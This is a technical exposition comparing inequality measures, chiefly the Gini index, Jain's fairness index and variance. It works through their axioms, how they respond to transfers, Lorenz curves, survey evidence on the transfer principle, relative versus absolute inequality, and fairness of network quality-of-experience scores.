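Interpreting G as a measure of deprivation depends on Runciman's claim about how people feel as well as on the arithmetic. Each gap in the sum is between two agents, and one could equally count it as an advantage for the better-off agent. The advantages in (1, 2, 6) are 0, 1/3 and 3, which also average 10/9. Yitzhaki also assumed that everyone compares themselves with the whole society, while acknowledging that Runciman was right that people choose narrower reference groups.

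When the vector contains utilities, interpreting G as a measure of deprivation depends on what those utilities include. If an agent's utility depends only on its own bundle, as Endriss assumes, deprivation is an additional harm that the vector leaves out, and G can represent it. If the utilities already include resentment, adding G to the objective counts that resentment twice. For agents without feelings, such as network connections, G is only an average gap.

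### Two levels of utility

G has a simple formula when there are only two levels of utility. Suppose that a fraction u of the agents holds a fraction f of the total and that utilities are equal within each level. The Lorenz curve then consists of two straight lines that meet at the point (1 − u, 1 − f). Together with the diagonal they enclose a triangle with an area of (f − u)/2, and doubling it gives

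G = f − u.

If 20 per cent of drivers make 80 per cent of the trips, and the drivers within each group make equal numbers of trips, G is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Inequality within either group pushes the Lorenz curve further below the two straight lines, so f − u, the top group's share of the total minus its share of the agents, is a lower bound on G. In (1, 2, 6), the top third of the agents holds two-thirds of the total, so G is at least 0.333. The gap between the first two agents adds 0.037, which brings G to 0.370.

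If k of n agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini index G is 1 − k/n. Jain's index J is k/n in this case, so G = 1 − J. For example, if 10 of 100 agents share everything equally, J is 0.1 and G is 0.9.

Including agents who received nothing can greatly change a comparison between two Gini indices. Gini found that the concentration ratio for inheritances in the Australian state of Victoria was 80.5 per cent among people who left a taxable estate, compared with 92.7 per cent for fortunes among Danes who had fortunes. When he included people with nothing, the figures were 92.8 and 93.9 per cent, and most of the apparent difference disappeared.

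### Computing G

A program can compute G by sorting the utilities and then taking one weighted sum, which avoids calculating 499,500 separate gaps when there are 1,000 agents. Plata-Pérez and colleagues point out that the weights are symmetrical. For seven agents they are −6/7, −4/7, −2/7, 0, 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7, so the negative weights determine the positive ones. The order of agents with equal utilities doesn't affect the result.

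A system that tracks G must keep every agent's utility, because one agent's gain may change other agents' ranks, whereas J needs only two running sums. Some programs may follow Gini's original ratio and average over n(n − 1) pairs instead of n², which would give 0.556 instead of 0.370 for (1, 2, 6), so it is worth checking which version a program uses.

Analysts with only grouped data will underestimate G if they assign everyone in a group the group's average, because this removes the gaps inside each group. Pietra measured the effect on the concentration ratio for private land in Victoria in 1910. The ratio was 69.0 per cent with 30 size classes, 67.8 per cent with ten and 58.1 per cent with four.

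### The axioms that single out G

Plata-Pérez and colleagues prove that G is the only index that satisfies four conditions. The first two, which are familiar, are that the index does not depend on the unit of measurement or on which agent holds which utility. The third, *proportionality*, requires that when some agents have nothing and the rest share equally, the index equals the fraction with nothing. The fourth, *convexity in similar rankings*, requires that when two vectors have the same total and rank the agents in the same order, the index of any weighted average of the two equals the same weighted average of their indices.

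The proof divides a vector into layers. In (1, 2, 6), all three agents have a first unit, two of them have one more, and one has a further four. These layers contain 3, 2 and 4 of the 9 units, and the fractions of agents missing from them are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Proportionality fixes the index of each layer, and convexity requires averaging them in proportion to their size:

3/9 × 0 + 2/9 × 1/3 + 4/9 × 2/3 = 10/27.

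The index 1 − J equals G on every layer, so it satisfies proportionality. But it fails convexity, and its value for (1, 2, 6) is 0.341, compared with 0.370 for G. The choice between G and J on the basis of these axioms therefore depends on whether inequality should average across layers as convexity requires. Plata-Pérez and colleagues call convexity a technical requirement and give no ethical argument for it.

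Aaberge (1993), in *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings*, starts from a decision-maker who ranks Lorenz curves. The basic assumptions are that the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous, and that a curve which is nowhere below another ranks at least as high. Two further axioms concern mixtures:

- *Independence*: if one curve ranks at least as high as another, this remains true after mixing both with a third curve in the same proportions. The mixing averages the shares of the total held by each fraction of agents.
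- *Dual independence*: the same holds when the mixing averages the fractions of agents who hold each share of the total.

Aaberge illustrates independence with a flat-rate tax whose proceeds go back to the population in the same relative pattern under both distributions. The tax should not change which distribution the decision-maker prefers.

Independence alone leads to indices whose weights depend on rank, but these weights can follow many patterns. Among these indices, only G also satisfies dual independence. Dual independence implies that an index scaled from 0 to 1 equals the fraction of agents with nothing whenever the others share equally, and only G's rank weights, which rise in equal steps, produce this result. Aaberge's article *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings* (2001) presents the same characterisation.

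Aaberge also gives a family of indices for each axiom on its own. One member of each family, with L(p) as the height of the Lorenz curve at p, shows what the choice involves:

| Index | Axiom it satisfies | (1, 2, 6) | (0, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 6 ∫ (1 − p) L(p) dp | independence only | 0.519 | 0.593 |
| G = 1 − 2 ∫ L(p) dp | both | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 1 − 3 ∫ L(p)² dp | dual independence only | 0.461 | 0.387 |

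The index in the first row puts more weight on the worst-off, so it is higher for (0, 4, 5), where one agent has nothing. The index in the last row puts more weight on the top of the distribution, so it is higher for (1, 2, 6). G is the same for both. A designer who thinks (0, 4, 5) is worse because it leaves an agent with nothing can keep independence and rank-based weights, but must give up dual independence, and therefore G.

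Aaberge's axioms determine only how G ranks Lorenz curves, so the square of G satisfies them equally well. The convexity condition of Plata-Pérez and colleagues applies to the index's values and rules out the square. Their result is therefore more relevant when an index is added to total utility.

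## What transfers do to each index, and when the indices disagree

Variance, the Gini index (G) and Jain's index (J) all obey the transfer principle, so moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one lowers variance and G and raises J. They differ in how much a particular transfer changes them, so they can rank the same two allocations in opposite orders.

### Moving a small amount between two agents

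Suppose agent k gives an amount d to a worse-off agent j, and d is smaller than the gap x_k − x_j. The total and the mean stay the same, so the variance changes only through the sum of squares:

(x_j + d)² + (x_k − d)² − x_j² − x_k² = −2d(x_k − x_j − d).

A transfer of d from agent k to agent j changes the variance by −2d(x_k − x_j − d)/n. This change depends on the gap in utility between the two agents, but not on the other agents' utilities.

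For G, each unit of utility held at rank r carries the weight (2r − n − 1)/(n²μ). The giver loses d units at rank r_k and the receiver gains d units at rank r_j, so G changes by

−2d(r_k − r_j)/(n²μ).

The formula depends on how many ranks separate the two agents, which is one more than the number of agents between them, and not on the gap between their utilities. It holds as long as all agents keep their ranks. Once the receiver overtakes someone, r_j rises and each further unit transferred lowers G by less.

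Jain's index J is S²/(nQ), where S is the sum of the n agents' utilities and Q is the sum of their squares. Transferring d from agent k to a poorer agent j does not change S and changes Q by −2d(x_k − x_j − d). J therefore rises if d is less than the gap x_k − x_j, stays the same if d equals the gap, and falls if d is greater, as Jain, Chiu and Hawe proved in 1984. J stays the same when d equals the gap because the two agents have swapped utilities.

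Suppose five agents have utilities (0, 4, 5, 6, 10), and a designer can move one unit either from the agent with 10 to the agent with 6 or from the agent with 6 to the agent with 4.

| Transfer of one unit | Result | Utility gap | Ranks apart | Variance | J | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 4, 5, 6, 10) | – | – | 10.4 | 0.706 | 0.352 |
| from 10 to 6 | (0, 4, 5, 7, 9) | 4 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.731 | 0.336 |
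| from 6 to 4 | (0, 5, 5, 5, 10) | 2 | 2 | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.320 |

The transfer from 10 to 6 improves variance and J more, because the two agents' utilities are further apart. The transfer from 6 to 4 improves G more, because the agent with 5 ranks between those two agents. In a large group, G therefore responds most to transfers where agents are most crowded in the distribution, since a given gap in utility spans the most ranks there.

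None of the three indices gives special priority to the worst-off agents. Moving one unit from an agent with 6 to one with 2 lowers the variance exactly as much as moving it from an agent with 106 to one with 102.

These formulas also show in what sense the indices are non-linear. Total utility is a linear function of the vector, because a unit adds 1 to it whoever receives it and however many units came before. In an inequality index the value of a unit depends on who gives, who receives and how much has already moved. Starting from (1, 2, 6), suppose the third agent gives more and more to the first:

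| Units moved | Result | Variance | J | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 6) | 4.67 | 0.659 | 0.370 |
| 1 | (2, 2, 5) | 2.00 | 0.818 | 0.222 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 4) | 0.67 | 0.931 | 0.148 |
| 2.5 | (3.5, 2, 3.5) | 0.50 | 0.947 | 0.111 |
| 5 | (6, 2, 1) | 4.67 | 0.659 | 0.370 |

The first unit transferred lowers the variance by 2.67 and the second lowers it by 1.33. The Gini index G falls piecewise linearly, by 0.148 over the first unit and 0.074 over the second, and its slope changes when the first agent catches up with the second agent.

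### Two ways of dividing 20 units

Suppose four agents have a total utility of 20, and one allocation gives (1, 1, 9, 9) while another gives (2, 3, 3, 12).

| Utility vector | Variance | J | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 9, 9) | 16 | 0.610 | 0.400 |
| (2, 3, 3, 12) | 16.5 | 0.602 | 0.375 |

The allocation (1, 1, 9, 9) is fairer by variance and J, but (2, 3, 3, 12) is fairer by G. Variance and J must agree here because the two allocations have the same mean. The differences are small, but a program that picks the allocation with the best index value would choose differently depending on which index it used.

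The indices disagree because of the agent with 12. Its distance from the mean is 7, which contributes 49 of the 66 in the sum of squares for (2, 3, 3, 12). G is based on the gaps between pairs, without squaring them. The gaps in (2, 3, 3, 12) are 0, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 10, a total of 30, while (1, 1, 9, 9) has four gaps of 8, a total of 32.

The transfer formulas show why the two indices disagree. To get from (1, 1, 9, 9) to (2, 3, 3, 12), the third agent gives one unit to the first and two to the second, and then gives three more to the fourth, who is by then better off. The gifts to the two poorer agents lower the variance by 8.5 and G by 0.1. The gift to the richest raises the variance by 9 but G by only 0.075, because the third and fourth agents are adjacent in rank, so the variance rises overall and G falls.

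The Lorenz curves show the same mixture of gains and losses:

| Worst-off fraction of agents | Share held in (1, 1, 9, 9) | Share held in (2, 3, 3, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 75% | 55% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve for (2, 3, 3, 12) is higher among the worst-off half and lower at the 75 per cent mark. The curves cross where the worst-off 62.5 per cent of agents hold 32.5 per cent of the total. The difference in G depends on the areas between the curves on each side of the crossing, and the area on the left is larger.

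### Atkinson's theorem

In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proved a result about ways of dividing a fixed total of income. As *Inequality and welfare in market economies* (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990) sets it out, welfare is the sum of the same function u of each person's income. The function u is increasing and strictly concave, so each extra unit of income adds something, but less than the one before. One division is better for every such u exactly when its Lorenz curve is higher. If the two curves cross, some choices of u therefore favour one division and some favour the other. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, and, according to Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017), Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.

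The mathematics behind the result is older, and economists call it the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, give a version that applies to any two vectors x and y with the same number of agents and the same total. Three statements are equivalent:

1. A series of transfers from better-off to worse-off agents leads from y to x.
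2. The sum of u(x_i) is at least as large as the sum of u(y_i) for every concave u.
3. The Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y.

If x has a higher curve than y, a series of transfers leads from y to x. Any index that obeys the transfer principle and ignores who holds which utility must show less inequality after each transfer, so all such indices agree that x is more equal. For example, the curve for (2, 4, 6, 8) is above the curve for (1, 1, 9, 9) everywhere except at the ends. Starting from (1, 1, 9, 9), the third agent gives three units to the second, and the fourth gives one to the first. The variance drops from 16 to 5, G falls from 0.400 to 0.250, and J rises from 0.610 to 0.833.

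When the curves cross, no such series exists in either direction, and for every index that favours one vector, another that also satisfies the transfer principle favours the other. With u(x) = √x, (1, 1, 9, 9) scores 8 and (2, 3, 3, 12) scores 8.34. With u(x) = 30x − x², also increasing and strictly concave over this range, the scores are 436 and 434. Choosing between the two vectors therefore requires a value judgement about how much a gain at the bottom is worth compared with a loss further up. Dalton asked in 1920 for the values behind inequality measures to be stated, but according to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), nobody did so fully until Atkinson.

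When two Lorenz curves cross, the indices can disagree but don't have to. If (2, 3, 3, 12) becomes (2, 3, 4, 11), its curve still crosses that of (1, 1, 9, 9), but its variance is 12.5, J is 0.667 and G is 0.350, so it is now fairer than (1, 1, 9, 9) by all three indices.

Some of these cases can be settled by also requiring that a transfer across a given gap count for more the worse off the two agents are. If the curves cross once, every additive welfare function that meets this condition favours the vector whose curve is higher at the bottom, provided that its variance is no larger than the other's. This result favours (2, 3, 4, 11), but it does not decide the original pair, because the variance of (2, 3, 3, 12) is 16.5 and that of (1, 1, 9, 9) is 16.

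*Dynamic Lorenz Dominance* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2026) calls the Lorenz comparison "the foundational consensus" for measuring inequality at one point in time.

### How far J and G can drift apart

When k of n agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, J = 1 − G. In general, a high G rules out a high J. This bound follows from writing G as a covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means.

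The weight (2i − n − 1)/n that G puts on the agent at rank i is twice the distance between the relative rank i/n and its average. So

G = 2 cov(x, i/n) / μ.

A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the relative ranks 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 is √((1 − 1/n²)/12), which is less than 1/√12. Writing σ for the standard deviation of the utilities, G is at most 2σ/(μ√12), and since σ/μ is the coefficient of variation (CV),

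G ≤ CV/√3.

Squaring gives CV² ≥ 3G², and because J = 1/(1 + CV²),

J ≤ 1/(1 + 3G²).

If G is 0.4, J can therefore be at most 0.676, and the J of (1, 1, 9, 9) is lower, at 0.610. The bound is tightest when utilities rise in equal steps from one agent to the next, because utility is then a linear function of rank.

Three textbook distributions show how loose the bound is in a large group: the uniform, which spreads utilities evenly from zero to some maximum, the exponential and the lognormal. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of utility follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a larger s gives a longer upper tail. The lognormal's J is e^(−s²) and its G is erf(s/2), where erf is the error function.

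| Distribution | G | J | Highest J possible at that G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Exponential | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Lognormal, s = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.779 | 0.814 |
| Lognormal, s = 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.445 | 0.596 |
| Lognormal, s = 1.5 | 0.711 | 0.105 | 0.397 |

The uniform distribution reaches the bound exactly. G and J disagree on the exponential and the lognormal with s = 0.9, as they do on the two ways of dividing 20 units. The lognormal is more equal than the exponential by G but less equal by J, because J squares the utilities, which gives heavy weight to the few very large ones in the lognormal's tail.

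There is no matching lower bound. Suppose 10,000 agents share a resource, one of them holds 10.01 per cent of it, and the others divide the rest equally. G is 0.10, which most readers would call close to equality, and 9,999 agents each have 90 per cent of the average. J is 0.0099, as low as if about 99 agents had shared everything equally and the rest had received nothing. An operator who fears that one user will take over the system has reason to watch J, while G better describes how a typical pair of users compares.

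### Whether people judge as the indices do

If the choice between crossing curves is a value judgement, the indices can be compared with people's own judgements of fairness. Grappiolo, Martínez and Yannakakis collected such judgements in *Validating Generic Metrics of Fairness in Game-based Resource Allocation Scenarios*, using videos of a computer game. In the game, a character carries balls, one at a time, to between two and five receivers. Each receiver's satisfaction rises with the size of the ball it gets and otherwise fades, and viewers can see its level from how opaque the receiver's hat is. The researchers recorded six ways of handing out the balls for each number of receivers. They then asked volunteers, recruited through Facebook, to watch two videos and say in which one the carrier behaved more fairly. The answers came from 141 people and covered 240 pairs of videos.

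The volunteer had a clear preference in 147 of the pairs. For these pairs, the researchers computed each index on the final satisfaction levels and counted how often it matched the volunteer's preference.

| Measure | Matches out of 147 |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 107 (73%) |
| G | 113 (77%) |
| J | 114 (78%) |
| Entropy | 114 (78%) |
| Measure built for the game | 116 (79%) |

All of them did far better than chance, and the differences between them are too small to justify choosing one over another. G, J and entropy had to produce identical results with two receivers, because in that case any index that is unaffected by the unit of measurement and satisfies the transfer principle depends only on the poorer agent's share.

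J and the CV always rank allocations in the same order, so the CV would also have matched 114 answers. Grappiolo and colleagues are therefore wrong to expect the CV to do as badly as the standard deviation, and wrong to attribute the standard deviation's weaker result to its use of the mean as a reference point. The standard deviation probably did worse because it ignores the size of the average satisfaction, which differed between videos.

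In the other 93 answers, the volunteer found both videos equally fair (30) or both unfair (63). Calling both unfair means judging them against a standard of fairness rather than against each other, and no index of this kind supplies such a standard. The measure built for the game tracks the difference between a red and a blue group of receivers during play. With three receivers, it matched 35 of 41 answers and J matched 29, so some viewers apparently paid attention to groups and to the order of events, both of which a final utility vector leaves out.

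Unlike the game, which tests whole indices, the questionnaires that Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell began publishing in 1992 test the transfer principle itself. Their later book, Amiel and Cowell (1999), examines whether economists' idea of inequality differs from the public's. Jancewicz's *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* describes the first study, which covered 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. One question asked which of the income lists (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13) was more unequal. Moving one unit from the middle person to the next one down turns the first list into the second, which lowers the variance from 18 to 17.2 and G from 0.343 to 0.331, and raises J from 0.731 to 0.740. Only 35 per cent of the students chose the first list as more unequal, and 42 per cent chose the second. When the questionnaire described such a transfer in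 words, 60 per cent agreed that it reduced inequality.

Later studies, mostly by Amiel and Cowell, alone or with colleagues, used other lists of incomes. Aymeric and Magdalou collect five of these studies, each with between 134 and 653 students. Most questions used the incomes (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). Depending on the study, 54 to 80 per cent of students agreed that moving one unit from the richest person to the poorest reduced inequality, but only 33 to 58 per cent agreed when the unit went from the person with 9 to the person with 5. At most 26 per cent of students in any study answered every question as the transfer principle requires.

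Aymeric and Magdalou then ran an experiment in January 2021 on 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Each participant compared 44 pairs of income lists for five people who were alike in everything but income, and could answer that one list was less unequal or that the two were equivalent. One question in each block of eleven offered perfect equality as an option, to check that participants understood the task. Fewer than half (448) passed all four checks. This group judged that a transfer reduced inequality in 52 per cent of their answers, that the lists were equivalent in 34 per cent and that inequality had risen in 14 per cent.

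The answers depended strongly on who took part in the transfer. The first block always started from (2, 6, 10, 14, 18). The table shows the answers of the same 448 people, along with the effects on variance and G, which are calculated from the transfer formulas and averaged over the transfers of each type.

| One unit goes | Agreed that inequality fell | Fall in variance | Fall in G |
|---|---|---|---|
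| from the richest to the poorest | 67% | 6.0 | 0.032 |
| to the poorest, from someone in the middle | 58% | 2.8 | 0.016 |
| from the richest, to someone in the middle | 48% | 2.8 | 0.016 |
| between two people in the middle | 32% | 1.7 | 0.011 |

Agreement is highest where the indices fall most, perhaps partly because people notice large changes and miss small ones. That cannot explain the ten-point gap between the two middle rows, where the effects on variance and G are identical. These respondents cared more about raising the poorest than about bringing down the richest, although the two count equally in variance, J and G. Respondents on the far left were more likely than those on the far right to accept transfers to the poorest (65 against 56 per cent) and less likely to accept transfers from the richest (48 against 55 per cent).

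The researchers also used each person's answers to estimate weights for the ranks. In the *extended Gini* family, a single number η sets how fast the weights decline from poorest to richest. All weights are equal at η = 1, and η = 2 gives G. The median estimate of η was 2.23 by one method and 2.04 by another, both close to the value for G, but the estimates varied widely and a quarter were above 5 or 6. When the researchers no longer assumed that a single η set the weights, only 10 to 36 per cent of people had weights that respect the transfer principle. So although the median was close to G, not many people weighted the ranks as G does. The extended Gini fitted about 70 per cent of respondents better than a sum of power functions of income, but the experiment did not test variance or J against G.

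### Replies to those who reject the transfer principle

Some defenders of the principle question what the questionnaires measured. Jancewicz repeated the 1992 study with 132 Polish students and then interviewed ten people, most of whom had given puzzling answers. Most interviewees had not noticed that the numerical question involved a transfer. They saw that (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) rises in even steps and that (1, 5, 6, 10, 13) does not, and some ticked "the same" when they did not know. The students' numerical and verbal answers were statistically unrelated. When Jancewicz pointed out that their answers conflicted, interviewees reluctantly gave up either the principle or their numerical answer.

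Much of the apparent rejection is also indifference. Aymeric and Magdalou write that up to 60 per cent of respondents reject standard transfers, but that includes everyone who called the lists equivalent. Transfers in the middle were the least popular kind. In the group that passed the checks, 18 per cent of answers about them were that inequality had risen, and 42 per cent were that it had not changed. The second answer is compatible with the weak form of the transfer principle, which holds that a transfer never makes inequality worse.

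These replies do not explain away the evidence. People who had passed every check still preferred transfers to the poorest, and some interviewees gave a reason unrelated to confusion. In (1, 2, 5, 6), if the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 2, the poorest falls further behind the rest and the richest contributes nothing.

Others defend the principle on ethical grounds, where survey results are limited evidence. The legal scholar Adler argues that, suitably framed, it is "a very plausible principle of distributive justice". Jancewicz compares the questionnaires with experiments in which people break the standard axioms of rational choice. Those experiments led to better descriptions of behaviour, but many theorists still hold that a careful decision-maker should obey the axioms. The comparison has limits, because "inequality" is an ordinary word, and a government can mislead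 the public by publishing an index that departs from its ordinary meaning. This matters less for an index used inside an allocation program, whose designer has to justify the allocations.

The questionnaires asked about incomes, and the complaint about the poorest person also changes when the numbers are utilities. If the poorest agent in (1, 2, 5, 6) suffers from being left behind, its utility drops below 1, so the change is no longer a pure transfer and the principle does not apply. If the agents are programs or network connections, they cannot feel left behind. The point about the richest agent still applies in both cases, but it concerns who ought to give something up rather than how unequal the result is.

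Critics also face a problem of consistency. Moving one unit from the richest to the poorest in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) has the same result as four smaller moves between neighbours, from 13 to 10, from 11 to 7, from 8 to 4 and from 5 to 1. Anyone who thinks that all four steps increase inequality cannot also think that the whole transfer reduces it. A critic who objects only to the middle steps can consistently think so, but must then hold that the steps at the ends outweigh them. The economists Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes worked out principles under which a transfer is sure to reduce inequality only if everyone poorer than the receiver gains as much, or everyone richer than the giver gives as much, or both.

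A designer who shares the respondents' concern for the poorest can often act on it by changing the weights, without giving up the principle. In the extended Gini family with η = 3, the five ranks in (2, 6, 10, 14, 18) have weights of 0.488, 0.296, 0.152, 0.056 and 0.008. Moving a unit from 14 to 2 then raises the weighted sum by 0.432, and moving one from 18 to 6 raises it by 0.288. Under G, the weights are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, and both transfers raise the sum by 0.24.

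## Changing the unit, the zero point or the number of agents

A transfer moves utility between agents without changing the total or the number of agents. Other changes involve no transfer, such as switching to another unit, giving every agent the same bonus, or merging two identical groups. People disagree about whether these changes affect inequality.

| Change to (1, 2, 6) | Result | Variance | J | G |
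|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 6) | 4.67 | 0.659 | 0.370 |
| multiply by 10 | (10, 20, 60) | 466.7 | 0.659 | 0.370 |
| add 10 to everyone | (11, 12, 16) | 4.67 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| copy every agent | (1, 1, 2, 2, 6, 6) | 4.67 | 0.659 | 0.370 |

Adding a positive constant c to every utility raises the mean but leaves the gaps between agents unchanged. G therefore falls to Gμ/(μ + c), and J rises to 1/(1 + variance/(μ + c)²). If c is large enough, any vector looks almost equal by G and J. For (1, 2, 6), adding 10 to every utility lowers G from 0.370 to 0.370 × 3/13 ≈ 0.085, and adding 90 lowers it to 0.012, although the third agent is still five units ahead of the first.

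Multiplying every utility by *a* multiplies the variance by *a*². *The Landscape of Fairness* (2025), a paper on computer networks, therefore marks variance as not scale-invariant, and G, J and the coefficient of variation (CV) as scale-invariant. A change of unit doesn't affect rankings by variance, because it multiplies the variance of every vector by the same number. It causes a problem when a program adds the variance to a quantity that grows by a different factor, such as total utility.

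### Relative and absolute inequality

Serge-Christophe Kolm argued in 1976 that treating inequality as unchanged when all incomes change by the same proportion is a value judgement. Ostasiewicz (2017), in *Comparing Some Properties of Leftist and Rightist Measures of Inequality*, recounts his example. After the French general strike of 1968, the Grenelle agreements raised all pay by 13 per cent, and many low-paid workers felt cheated. For wages of (1, 2, 6), the rises would be 0.13, 0.26 and 0.78. G and J would not change, but the gap between top and bottom would grow from 5 to 5.65 and the variance from 4.67 to 5.96.

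Kolm called a measure "rightist" if it stays the same when every agent's amount is multiplied by the same factor, and "leftist" if it stays the same when the same amount is added to each. Most economists now call the first kind *relative* and the second *absolute*. G, J and the CV are relative, while variance, the standard deviation and μG are absolute. Economists also call μG, Yitzhaki's average deprivation, the *absolute Gini*.

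Relative and absolute measures both have awkward consequences. In *Global Inequality*, Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp imagine that everyone's income doubles, so that the richest person can buy two yachts instead of one and the poorest two chickens instead of one. Relative measures do not change. Joshua Greenstein, in *unequal inequalities revisited* (Developing Economics, 2017), cites an example from the economist S. Subramanian against the absolute view. The absolute gap between a person with nothing and a person with $1 million is the same as between people with $1 million and $2 million, but few would call the two cases equally unequal. G is 0.5 in the first case and 0.167 in the second.

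Kolm's political labels fit only when incomes rise. In 1931, sailors of the British Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon opposed a pay cut of one shilling a day because they would "bear a bigger proportionate cut than the officers". Cutting everyone's pay by the same amount leaves absolute inequality unchanged but raises relative inequality, so the lower-paid sailors' objection relied on a relative measure.

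Between the two views lie *centrist* measures, which rise when all incomes grow in proportion and fall when everyone receives the same amount. One of them, proposed by Manfred Krtscha, is the variance divided by the mean, which equals the CV times the standard deviation. It stays constant if half of each extra dollar goes to people in proportion to what they have and the other half goes to everyone equally. The three views give different answers when the total of (1, 2, 6) doubles from 9 to 18 and inequality is to stay the same:

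| Measure held constant | Resulting vector |
|---|---|
| G or J | (2, 4, 12) |
| Variance divided by mean | (3.17, 4.59, 10.24) |
| Variance | (4, 5, 9) |

The choice between relative and absolute measures can reverse an empirical finding. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues estimated inequality among all the world's people from 1975 to 2010. It fell substantially when measured by G and the CV, mainly because differences between countries narrowed, but rose throughout when measured by the standard deviation and the absolute Gini. They then recalculated the 2010 figures as if every country had the low domestic inequality of the Nordic countries, and still found a very large increase in the absolute measures since 1975.

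Some absolute measures have a further defect, which is that a change of unit can reverse their rankings. Kolm's own index is

K = (1/α) × ln[ (1/n) Σ e^(α(μ − x_i)) ],

where a larger α puts more weight on the worst-off. With α = 1 it separates two vectors that variance, J and G cannot, scoring 1.22 for (1, 2, 6) and 1.93 for (0, 4, 5). It also scores 3.31 for (1, 1, 9, 9) and 2.17 for (2, 3, 3, 12). If those numbers are cents and an analyst converts them to dollars without adjusting α, the scores become 0.00080 and 0.00081, and the second vector now counts as more unequal. Variance cannot do this.

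Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, reviews several questionnaires and reports that some respondents hold the relative view, while others hold the absolute view or an intermediate one. He also reports that a person's view can depend on how large the incomes are.

### Where zero lies

The dispute is about income, which has a clear zero, but utility often has none. In standard decision theory, an agent's choices among gambles fix its utilities only up to the unit and the zero point, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A temperature of 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and for the same reason the ratios of utilities that G and J depend on may be meaningless. In (1, 2, 6), for example, it may make no sense to say that the agent with 6 has three times the utility of the agent with 2.

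Ebert's theorem links the view of inequality to the choice of zero point. He considers rules for changing all incomes that leave inequality the same, and requires that each rule be a linear formula, that rules can be chained and undone, and that the same rules apply to every distribution. Every set of rules that meets these conditions is either the absolute view or the relative view measured from some zero point d, where each rule subtracts d from each income, multiplies by a common factor and adds d back. With d = 0 this is ordinary relative inequality, and a negative d gives an intermediate view.

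A positive d gives what Ebert calls an "ultra-rightist" view. With d = 1,000, the incomes (2,000, 4,000) are as unequal as (3,000, 7,000), although the richer person has gained 75 per cent and the poorer 50. Ebert expects few people to accept this. It is less strange if 1,000 is what a person needs to survive, because the amounts left over then both double, from 1,000 and 3,000 to 2,000 and 6,000. Moving the zero of (1, 2, 6) from −10 to 1 lowers J from 0.973 to 0.462.

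The choice of index also depends on how utility relates to income. Suppose utility is the base-10 logarithm of income. Incomes of 10, 100 and 1,000 then give utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and multiplying all incomes by ten raises the utilities to 2, 3 and 4. The variance of the utilities stays at 0.67, while G falls from 0.222 to 0.148. Under this assumption, someone who thinks a proportional rise leaves income inequality unchanged would have to measure utilities with an absolute index.

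Moving the zero point is guaranteed to leave variance unchanged only if it moves by the same amount for every agent. If each agent has its own arbitrary zero, moving the third agent's zero up by five units turns (1, 2, 6) into (1, 2, 1), which changes all three indices.

### Jain's index and satisfaction scores

The problem arises when network operators ask users to rate a service, typically from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Engineers call what these ratings measure *quality of experience*, and many computed J from the scores. Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues (2016) objected in *Definition of QoE Fairness in Shared Systems* that the result depends on how the scale is numbered. J is 0.90 if half the users give a score of 1 and half give 2, and it is also 0.90 if half give 2 and half give 4, because the second set of scores is double the first. But a score of 4 does not mean twice the satisfaction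 of a 2.

Two years later, Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues (2018), in *A new QoE fairness index for QoE management*, set out the argument in full. J needs a scale with a true zero, and opinion scores have none. They therefore demand that a fairness index stay the same when every score Y becomes aY + b, for any b and any a other than zero. A negative a turns a scale of delight into a scale of annoyance. Their index is

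F = 1 − 2σ/(H − L),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and L and H are the ends of the scale. The largest possible σ is (H − L)/2, which occurs when half the users are at each end, so F runs from 0 to 1.

| Users | J on a 1–5 scale | J on a 0–1 scale | F on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at the top, 10% at the bottom | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10% at the top, 90% at the bottom | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

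On a 1–5 scale, J cannot fall below 5/9, the minimum for shares that differ by at most a factor of five. It reaches that value when five-sixths of the users score 1 and the rest score 5. J is 0.69 when half the users score 1 and half score 5, the split that Hoßfeld and colleagues regard as the least fair.

They also tested the indices on a real system in which up to 50 users at once downloaded the same web page over a slow shared link. A logarithmic formula from earlier user studies converted each loading time into a score. J gave different curves for the loading times, the scores from 1 to 5, and the same scores rescaled to 0–1. F gave the same curve for both sets of scores.

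The objection to J is sound wherever the zero is arbitrary, but F also has limits. It needs a scale with fixed ends, so it does not suit income or throughput. It also treats the steps of the scale as equal, which is doubtful for ratings such as "poor" and "fair". And since F is only a rescaled standard deviation, it cannot distinguish a neglected minority from a privileged one, as the table shows. Hoßfeld and colleagues intend this symmetry, but they get one comparison wrong. They write that a service with 10 per cent of users at 5 and the rest at 1 is fairer than one with half at 3 and half at 5. F is 0.40 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so it rates the second as fairer.

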